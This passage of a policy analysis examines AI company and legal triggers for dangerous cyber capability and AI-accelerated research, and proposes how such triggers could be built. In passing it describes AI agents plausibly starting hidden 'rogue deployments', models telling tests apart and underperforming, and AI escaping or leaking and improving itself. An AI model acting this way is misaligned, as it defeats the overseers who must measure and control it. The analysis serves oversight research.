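### OpenAI and the cyber threshold

OpenAI's clearest decision of 2026 concerned cyberattacks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments.

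A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.

OpenAI took precautions without waiting to find out whether Astra could do these things. It paused internal work on the model wherever security fell short of stricter new requirements, isolated its test environments, and limited Astra's access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring all agentic use of Astra, including during training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert a security team, which can interrupt dangerous activity.

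This decision also rested on judgement, since the tests were preliminary and OpenAI had to weigh them against expert opinion. But the question was easier to answer, because testers can give a model a well-defended system, see whether it breaks in, and may have an answer within days. They don't need a baseline, several generations of models or a theory about what caused the result. A false alarm would mainly have delayed one model.

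Cyber capabilities were also why Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the limit. Most of the argument about acceleration concerned the finding on automated research, but that finding did not lead to any restrictions on the model.

OpenAI's August statement did not rate Astra on self-improvement, although AI agents in the company's research organisation were working about three times as many hours as people that month. If a company treated research acceleration as OpenAI treated cyberattacks, it would have to act as soon as it could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to act on its July models, because METR found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed.

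## Which scenarios would slip past the current triggers?

A company could apply its policy honestly and still miss a takeoff because the wording of its trigger doesn't cover what happened or because nobody could measure the change in time. The eight scenarios below test the company policies and laws in force in December 2026.

### Better algorithms, same compute

Suppose a developer stops increasing its training compute at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold in California's law, while AI helps it improve its algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency used to grow 3x a year and now grows 9x. After two years, the developer's models are as capable as if it had used 81 times as much compute with the old algorithms, but California's law still doesn't cover them. The EU's lower threshold has covered them from the start, so the speedup doesn't set off a new trigger there either.

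The companies' rate triggers wouldn't fire if compute stayed flat while algorithms improved 9x a year. Effective compute would then grow 9x a year, which is Anthropic's illustrative baseline. Davidson's proposed warning sign, which counts only software progress, would fire after 18 months.

Anthropic could fairly reply that safety testers have as much time as before if the overall pace hasn't changed. However, the pace would jump to 1.5 times the baseline if compute started growing 3x a year again. Davidson also points out that a company can currently rule out extremely rapid progress at a rival by looking at roughly how much compute the rival has. Competitors would lose that reassurance, and might take more risks for fear of falling behind.

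Lawmakers can still use compute thresholds to decide which companies a law covers, but not to distinguish safe software progress from dangerous progress. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger threshold for AI that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year using "little compute", defined as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. Based on the largest known training run, this allows up to 5 × 10²⁸ operations, so the improvement could happen far above the legal thresholds or well below them.

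### A strong model that never leaves the company

A company can keep its best model for its own research, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and checks that start at release would then not apply. In 2025, the US and British government institutes for AI testing assessed models only before external deployment. Clymer and colleagues found that the institutes had no way to track models used internally. California's law now covers some risks from internal use, but it does not cover faster research.

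AI companies can also achieve much more with a model internally than the public can with the same model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates very roughly that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do.

Anthropic's policy covers internal models. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that one poses significantly greater risks, from automated research or misalignment, than the models it has already analysed publicly. But the 30 days start with the determination, not the model's first use. If staff use a model for two months before that determination, the public may wait three months from first use for the analysis. If AI were advancing at double its usual pace, those three months would contain six months of ordinary progress. Anthropic must also include in its regular risk reports any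 internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A model that ran thousands of experiments on questions chosen by people might not meet that description.

The best defence of the current system is that outsiders have started to assess companies' internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. For misalignment risks, METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of a single model when it is publicly released.

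Anthropic has also begun to publish figures about its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of that research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. All of these disclosures are voluntary. According to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models even during its 11-week study of Anthropic.

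### An acceleration credited to people or chips

The rate triggers of all three leading companies apply only if AI caused the acceleration, so a company that attributes it to new ideas or larger training runs does not have to declare that its trigger was met. Something close to this may already have happened. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued. In October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner reports that the company added a week later that this had happened in the past.

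Anthropic's explanation of 2025 was probably right, since METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a larger role late that year. METR now tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. A company can therefore give the correct cause at first and keep giving it after it is no longer true. Because AI's contribution grows gradually, no particular event forces the company to reconsider.

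The attribution rule can determine whether a trigger fires when a company is close to the threshold. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's trigger can fire in this case because its attribution rule is loose, but a trigger that required AI to cause the whole doubling would not.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. METR's estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR calculated 1.97x, just below the threshold, from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report.

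Defenders can point out that an acceleration from one good idea may end on its own, whereas one caused by AI may reinforce itself. They can add that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold, and that Anthropic did declare the threshold met in November. But the companies don't have to take extra precautions while they investigate the cause, and Davidson thinks many of the same precautions may be necessary even if AI isn't responsible.

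### Steady growth to a dangerous level

AI could become dangerous without its progress speeding up. The post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons grew about 3x a year before 2024 and about 10x a year after. In November 2026, METR still estimated 10x growth a year. The table starts from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and projects growth at that same 10x rate.

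| Time from start | Time horizon | Equivalent in full-time work | Pace compared with 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 1.5 days | 1x |
| 1 year | 120 hours | 3 weeks | 1x |
| 2 years | 1,200 hours | 7 months | 1x |
| 3 years | 12,000 hours | 6 years | 1x |

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do projects that take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours. AI reaches that level after 27 months, in spring 2028, and no rate trigger fires. At double the pace, the horizon would grow 100x a year, from 12 hours to 1,200 in the first year. At five times the pace, it would reach 1.2 million hours in that year.

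The choice of baseline could reverse this result. Growth of 10x a year is about 2.1 times the pace of 3x a year (since 3^2.1 ≈ 10), so a trigger set at twice the pre-2024 rate would have fired already. If Anthropic's baseline includes the years just after 2024, the faster pace would be treated as normal.

Steady progress can still leave too little time. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If the horizon grows 10x a year, it reaches 20 hours two years before it reaches 2,000 hours. In this example, it passes the 20-hour mark within three months of the start, so the preparations should have begun by spring 2026.

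Current policies handle this scenario well because they also contain level triggers. Anthropic's substitution test, Google DeepMind's automation level and OpenAI's test for a research agent better than human scientists can all fire even if progress continues at a constant pace. Steady growth is also the easiest kind to forecast. But the level is hard to measure, since timing two people on each of 50 such projects would take about 100 years of full-time work.

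### Several companies at 1.5x

Suppose four companies each gain 16 points a year on a capability index before AI helps with research. Ten points come from a company's own ideas and two from each of its three rivals, through published papers and staff who change jobs. AI then makes research 1.5 times as fast at all four. In the last row of the table, the share of each company's ideas that reaches the others also doubles.

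| Situation | Points from own ideas | Points from three rivals | Total a year | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 10 | 6 | 16 | 1x |
| Research 1.5x as fast | 15 | 9 | 24 | 1.5x |
| Research 1.5x as fast, twice the spread | 15 | 18 | 33 | 2.1x |

If progress across the whole industry runs at 1.5x its usual pace, companies make three years of progress in two, but none reaches Anthropic's 2x trigger or OpenAI's 5x trigger. Google DeepMind's trigger might fire, since "substantially" faster could mean 1.5x, but the company decides whether it does.

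With the extra sharing, each company's measured pace passes 2x. The sharing alone would have brought 22 points a year, so AI adds 11, of which only five come from the company's own faster research and six from its rivals'. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their triggers to the effects of their own models, so either could truthfully say that its models had not doubled its pace. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whose automation has to be responsible for the speedup.

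The assumption that several companies speed up together is realistic. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post published shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, estimates that research engineering had become about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic. With Redwood Research's constants, that engineering speedup would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

An industry total can accelerate even when no single company does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x. The total accelerated mostly because Anthropic's share of it grew. The amount of research AI agents do could accelerate in the same way.

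No policy or law in force obliges anyone to act on an industry-wide figure. Pooling companies can also hide an acceleration as well as reveal one. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, falls from about 2x to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. Defenders of the current triggers still have some grounds to say that 1.5x is too close to ordinary variation to justify emergency measures, and that outsiders can already track the industry through released models.

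### More chips, or many more agents

AI progress could also speed up because factories make far more chips. If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, training compute would have to grow 27x a year, instead of 3x, to double the overall pace on Anthropic's illustrative baseline. Anthropic's acceleration test deliberately excludes progress from extra compute. The legal thresholds count compute, but only for each model separately, and the largest models have already passed them.

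The case is less clear if AI helped to design the chips or run the factories. Anthropic's policy counts the "automation of research and/or engineering" as a cause but lists compute among the other factors. Chips that AI designed would fit both descriptions.

Defenders can reply that a surge in chips is hard to hide and slow to arrive. As Davidson notes, companies have to wait for new generations of chips and for investors' money, which gives everyone else time to react.

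A company could speed up its research by running 100 times as many copies of a model it already has, and tests of the model's abilities would give the same results as before. Anthropic's substitution test could also miss the change because of its cost limit. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, or $1 billion in total. If agents could do all their work for $6 billion, they would not set off the trigger, because the limit in this case is $5 billion. Anthropic could afford this, since it already spends more than $6 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter.

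The acceleration test would eventually fire if the agents doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's published figures on how it divides its compute might show the change sooner, but they are not a trigger. Most of the extra agents might also achieve little, as Trammell's work on parallel research suggests.

### A narrow skill that speeds up everything

An AI can make researchers much faster without replacing them. Kwa credits coding agents alone with an uplift of more than 2x at Anthropic, although others at METR disagree. Clymer and colleagues describe a feedback loop that needs even less research ability, in which a model generates training data, learns from it and then generates better data. The model could improve rapidly this way while people still designed all the experiments.

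The triggers that require AI to replace researchers, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, would not fire. OpenAI's High level might fire, but it would require only stronger security. The companies' other rate triggers would fire only if the acceleration became large enough, and possibly only after it had happened.

Screening tests could fail for the same reason. Davidson suggests ten research tasks, reasoning that an AI that can't do at least five of them on its own wouldn't significantly accelerate progress. An AI that was extraordinary at only two tasks would pass as safe, even if those two had been the bottleneck for all the others. Davidson requires that such a mistake be very implausible, but someone has to choose the tasks before knowing where the bottleneck is. Any test can also miss an ability if the model recognizes that it is being tested or underperforms, and METR's *Notes* reported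 in November 2026 that recent models increasingly distinguish alignment tests from capability tests.

In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic replies that a narrow skill would have to be extraordinary to matter this much, and that staff would notice it. They might well notice the skill, but its effect on overall progress is harder to judge. Clymer and colleagues define automation without listing skills. They consider most research automated if a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. A narrow but essential tool could meet that standard. However, no company has tried the comparison, and staff would have to estimate both losses.

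### A follower with no policy

As of the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had no comparable published policy that would oblige them to act if their progress suddenly accelerated. The European and American thresholds might not apply either, because a follower can reach a given ability with less compute than the leader needed by copying published methods or distilling a stronger model. A follower may also earn too little for California's main duties to apply.

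Open weights make the problem harder to reverse. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI systems that leak or escape could keep improving, and that beyond the paper's danger threshold, a few people with generic technical skills could be enough to help them. The same reasoning applies to a model whose weights are released openly, because other people could continue improving it even if the developer stopped.

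A follower can also weaken the leaders' commitments, because Anthropic's duty to delay depends on its competitors. Suppose a rival with weak protections is eight months behind and moving at the ordinary pace. If Anthropic paused, the rival would catch up in eight months, or in four if its pace doubled. Anthropic's duty would end once the rival was about to build a comparable model, even though Anthropic's trigger had fired. Davidson would allow a similar exception to his proposed speed limits, but only for a competitor that is demonstrably less cautious.

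Defenders of the current system can answer that followers mostly learn from leaders, so the leaders' triggers should fire first and warn everyone else. Independent researchers can also examine open weights much more freely than a closed model. These safeguards depend on followers staying behind and releasing what they build, so they would fail if a follower found a better algorithm and kept the resulting model for internal use. Amodei argues that when many developers can build powerful models, safety depends heavily on how each one builds them. This is part of his case for legislation, but a US law would have limited reach over a developer abroad.

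### Gaps in wording and gaps in measurement

The table shows how the main types of trigger would respond if companies applied them honestly. "Level" means a trigger for AI that can replace researchers, and "rate" means a trigger for faster progress.

| Scenario | Compute threshold | Level | Rate | Gap that wording could close | Gap in measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms, same compute | No new signal | Only if AI can replace researchers | No, if the total pace is unchanged | Software progress has no trigger of its own | Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely |
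| Internal model | Depends on the law | Yes, if the company tests the model | Yes, if the company counts the model | Reporting deadline starts with the company's determination | Outsiders see little of the evidence |
| Other causes get the credit | No | Only if AI can replace researchers | Depends on the attribution rule | No precautions required during an investigation | AI's contribution is hard to separate |
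| Steady growth | No new signal | Yes, if tests still work | No | Unclear which years count as the baseline | Very long tasks cost too much to test |
| Several companies at 1.5x | No | No | Not at 2x or 5x; perhaps at Google DeepMind | Nobody has to act on an industry total | Companies use different scales |
| More chips | No new signal | No | No, if compute gets the credit | Unclear whether AI-designed chips count | Effects of AI and chips overlap |
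| Many more agents | No | Only within the cost limit | Yes, but late | Cost limit excludes affordable teams | Value of each extra agent is unknown |
| Narrow research skill | No | No | Yes, if large enough, but perhaps late | Partial automation rarely requires a strong response | Effect on overall progress is uncertain |
| Follower with no policy | Only if a law applies | None | None | No policy, and only partial legal coverage | Little is visible before release |

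## How could a better trigger be built?

Better wording would close some of these gaps, but a trigger also has to fire early enough and rely on evidence that someone can collect. Researchers have published several designs, which differ most in how firmly they oblige a company to act.

### Four published designs

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* sets two deadlines, each with two safety measures. Clymer and colleagues developed the design from a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries. By the time AI agents do most of a developer's research and engineering, its staff should fully understand how the company trains and tests its models. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, such as for unauthorised training runs. By the time AI could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic capabilities, the developer should promptly tell its home government about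 any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research. It should also be able to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI itself from stealing its software.

Clymer and colleagues suggest three indicators for the first deadline: the amount of code that agents write, their success on tasks that take researchers weeks, and the opinions of technical staff. For the second, they add the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of uplift, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities. They give no numbers for any of these and describe the two thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a company could agree with the whole paper without ever being required to act.

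Davidson proposes that a company pause if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of software progress, or if a model passes a test on AI research tasks, unless strong protections are already in place. The test is included because the pace of progress might triple within weeks, leaving no time to notice a doubling. The company would measure its progress every two months. Davidson would count three years' progress in 18 months as proof of a doubling, but would accept one year's progress in six months if AI were very likely the cause.

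Davidson also proposes a speed limit: the company would work out how fast it could advance while its safety procedures still worked, and promise not to go faster. Suppose tests, outside review and repairs take three months, and the company wants to finish them before each doubling of its models' time horizon. Its limit is then four doublings, or 16x, a year. Growth of 10x a year is within that limit, but twice that pace, or 100x a year, exceeds it. A speed limit would also reassure rivals that the company wasn't secretly racing ahead. However, Davidson would let the company adopt a new policy with a higher limit, so the strength of the promise depends on the process for changing the policy.

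Karnofsky asks when a capability deserves a trigger at all, and gives five criteria:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability could cause harm.
- The protections are hard to put in place, since a company can simply adopt easy ones early.
- The potential damage is very high, with at least a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion or a smaller chance of losses above $100 billion.
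- The description is specific enough to guide the design of the hardest practical test.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

Automated AI research clearly meets the second and fifth. Karnofsky himself calls its worst dangers speculative and highly debatable, and a realistic test of research ability might take months. The fourth criterion is the most useful for judging existing policies. A phrase such as "substantially faster" fails it, because nobody could design a test from those words. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

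In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes replacing broad capability thresholds with "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a dangerous ability requires. For automated research, these might include noticing that an experiment's result is invalid. Standards bodies would draw up one list for the whole industry, and a company whose model had any of the listed skills would have to make a safety case before going further. Pistillo concedes that an international standard usually takes about three years. At the current pace, time horizons would grow about 1,000-fold in that time, so he suggests that companies first agree on a partial list among themselves. The list would still miss an AI that sped up research through a skill nobody had thought to include.

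The proposed triggers give different results when applied to METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. If software normally supplies half of all progress, that doubling is already about at Davidson's danger level. Clymer and colleagues' first deadline has probably passed too, because at an uplift of 2.5x, giving up AI would cut output by 60%, which is worse than losing half the technical staff. Whether Karnofsky's trigger has been met depends on how much acceleration counts as dramatic. Pistillo's trigger depends on a list that nobody has written yet, so it doesn't currently require any action.

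### How early should a trigger fire?

Suppose a company needs ten months to test a model, analyse the results and build new safeguards. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, time horizons grow in ten months by a factor of

2^(10/3.6) ≈ 7

The trigger therefore has to be about 7 times lower than the danger level. If AI became dangerous at a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, the trigger should be about 290 hours. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, the factor would be 2^(10/1.8), or about 47, and the trigger should be about 43 hours.

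| Time needed to prepare | Margin if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Margin if it doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 10 months | 7x | 47x |
| 24 months | 100x | 10,000x |

The last row matters because Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

If the pace doubled and a company kept its trigger at 290 hours, its models would reach the danger level five months after crossing the trigger, with the safeguards half finished. By the time the safeguards were ready, the models' time horizon would be about 13,700 hours, or nearly seven years of work.

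Even these margins are too small if the company learns late that it has crossed the trigger. If it tests every six months, it may need 16 months instead of ten, which raises the 7x margin to 22x. If the measured time horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests, the trigger should also drop from 290 hours to about 130.

A level trigger thus has the right margin for only one pace of progress, so a company needs to measure the rate to know whether the margin is still large enough. But a rate trigger doesn't show how far away the danger is. If the pace doubles when models can do one-hour tasks, about 20 months remain before they can do 2,000-hour tasks, but less than two months remain if it doubles when they can already do 1,000-hour tasks.

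A policy could combine level and rate by estimating the time left:

time left = d × log₂(L / C)

where d is the doubling time, L the danger level and C the current level. The trigger fires when the time left is shorter than the time needed to prepare. With a time horizon of 100 hours, a company is 4.3 doublings from 2,000 hours. That gives it almost 16 months at the current pace, so a ten-month trigger doesn't fire. At double the pace it has less than eight months, and the trigger fires even though the model is the same.

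This rule requires someone to choose a danger level, which is largely guesswork. It also depends on the latest doubling time, and a company may need most of a year to confirm that the pace has changed, so it would be safer to plan for the fastest pace that the evidence doesn't exclude. Relying on forecasts is a poor substitute for planning this way. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one either.

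### Any, all or most

No single indicator covers every scenario, so a policy needs several and a rule for combining them. Suppose a policy uses three indicators. Each detects 70% of real accelerations and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet periods, and their errors are unrelated. The table shows the results over 100 periods, ten of which contain a real acceleration.

| Rule | Real accelerations caught, out of 10 | False alarms in 90 quiet periods |
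|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 7 | 9 |
| Any of the three | 9.7 | 24 |
| Most (two of three) | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| All three | 3.4 | 0.1 |

The "most" rule does better than a single indicator on both counts, but only because the indicators' errors are unrelated. If all three indicators used the same benchmark scores, they would tend to fail together, and combining them would help little. A better set would use different kinds of data, such as a capability index, human hours per experiment and randomised trial results.

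A "most" rule also fails when only one indicator can detect the change, as might happen if a company ran far more copies of an existing model. An "any" rule would catch this, but it raises a false alarm whenever a single indicator does. If the indicators included the slope test from Ho and colleagues' simulations, which raised false alarms 38% of the time, the rule would raise an alarm in more than half of quiet periods.

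The sensible rule therefore depends on what the company must do when the alarm goes off. "Any" suits minor responses, such as running extra tests and calling an outside evaluator, while "most" suits a pause. "All" is hard to justify for starting a precaution, but it would be a reasonable rule for ending one, so that the company resumed only after every indicator had returned to normal.

Existing policies already combine conditions in this way, usually without discussing the error rates. Under Anthropic's policy, meeting either the substitution test or the acceleration test is enough, but the acceleration test requires all three of its conditions. If all three were met, and the company correctly recognised each one 80% of the time with unrelated mistakes, it would recognise all three only about half the time.

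### When the evidence is unclear

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used benchmark scores to estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A trigger set at 2x does not fire if the policy uses the central estimate, and is further from firing if somebody has to prove that the pace has doubled. It does fire if the company has to rule out a doubling. If the policy doesn't assign the burden of proof, the company can choose which of these tests to apply.

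Placing the burden of proof on the company would also give it a reason to pay for better tests, because poor data would set off the trigger sooner. But with very poor data, nobody could rule out a doubling, and the trigger would fire all the time. "Cannot rule out" therefore needs a probability threshold. If missing a real acceleration would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once the probability of an acceleration exceeds 10%. People will disagree about how much worse a miss would be, but they can at least settle that before a decision about a particular model depends on it.

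Drafters should also fix the baseline in advance. Davidson uses 2020–23, Karnofsky 2022–24, and METR March 2024 to October 2025, though AP (2026) described METR's finding as progress twice as fast as "a year ago". The policy should also specify whose models count. METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes other developers, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Drafters should decide between these explanations before a training run depends on the answer.

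### Who decides, and what can they see?

A company should not be the only judge of whether it must stop. An outside judge needs confidential data, and access to it has improved quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies assessed shared even the unedited reasoning of their internal models. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

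That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) describes the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

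METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, which had begun in August, had looser terms. METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers. The concern is legitimate because publishing a faster training method would make the problem worse. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see what kind of evidence was missing.

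Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for this role. METR shares a research centre with some AI company employees and acknowledges strong social ties between its staff and theirs. Gyges thinks this would disqualify many METR staff under the rules for financial auditors. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November study but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. The study team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR reports on its *Updates* page that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so staffing may improve.

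Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, but a government appoints those and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Until a law changes that, an evaluator can only publish its verdict or say that it can no longer reach one.

Confidential reports to governments would help if officials could act on them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments continuously test internal models and interview technical staff. They think officials may also need new powers to intervene quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists visibility into research automation among three priorities for policymakers. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

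### The case against precise triggers

Much of the case against exact thresholds comes from Anthropic's experience. Under its earlier policy, crossing a threshold could require very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for rewriting the policy in 2026. A company can also choose which models to count, which lets it keep its figure below the threshold without slowing down.

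A precise number can also hide how uncertain the measurement is. Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up below 2x, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain answer. The company's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Because the threshold was exactly 2x, a difference far smaller than the measurement error determined whether the company reported a speed-up above or below it.

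A numerical threshold also doesn't help if nobody knows how to measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy at the time a score of only 25% for quantifying its thresholds. The threshold for AI research was quite precise, but Anthropic hadn't explained how it would measure progress against it, and the other thresholds had no numbers.

Companies can also rewrite a threshold as they approach it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky argued for the change. Fourteen months after publishing his sketch of tripwires, he thought the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and preferred aspirational goals, according to Mowshowitz.

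I think these are better arguments against *automatic* consequences than against precise lines. Outsiders noticed that Anthropic had changed its threshold because they had definite wording to compare. METR could say that the July models had plausibly crossed the line only because the line was precise. Pistillo cites British government guidance that thresholds should be clear enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a company has met them. A delay would be a simple safeguard against rewriting. If a weaker threshold took effect only six months after publication, a company couldn't use it to excuse a model it was already training.

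### Regular risk assessments

The main alternative is to assess the overall risk at regular intervals and base the precautions on the result. Anthropic now does this every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Assessors can use any evidence, including kinds that the policy's drafters didn't anticipate, and can weigh one safeguard against another. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, for instance, bases its case on eight main claims about the models' hidden abilities, their goals and the company's safeguards.

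But the claims use terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so two people could accept every claim and still disagree about whether to pause. When Anthropic's rating for automated research worsened between February and August, no new precaution followed automatically. If the rating worsened slightly in each report, there might never be an obvious moment to act.

Outsiders also find these assessments hard to check. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages left out of the public version of the February report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Even then, METR agreed with the rating but rejected much of the argument for it. Anthropic's approach doesn't make clear whether a company passes if a reviewer accepts its conclusion but not its reasons.

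Reviews also take time. METR published its verdict on the August report on 5 November, almost four months after the last events the report covered. With an assessment every six months, reviewers may be judging models whose successors are already in use.

A trigger can fix the timing if crossing the line starts an assessment. The company would have to make a new safety case at once, and an outside evaluator would judge it. Under Pistillo's proposal, the company would not scale further until it had a convincing safety case. Davidson describes how the company could meanwhile pause development, give a few employees access to the new model and run a randomised trial of how much faster they work with it. If the company then decided to continue, it would review that decision every month for six months and set a harder test that would trigger another pause.

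A false alarm under this arrangement would delay work by weeks instead of a year, so the company would have less reason to dispute the measurement. The pressure would shift to the evaluator, who might have to reject a safety case when the use of billions of dollars of computing depended on the decision, which no evaluator has yet had to do.
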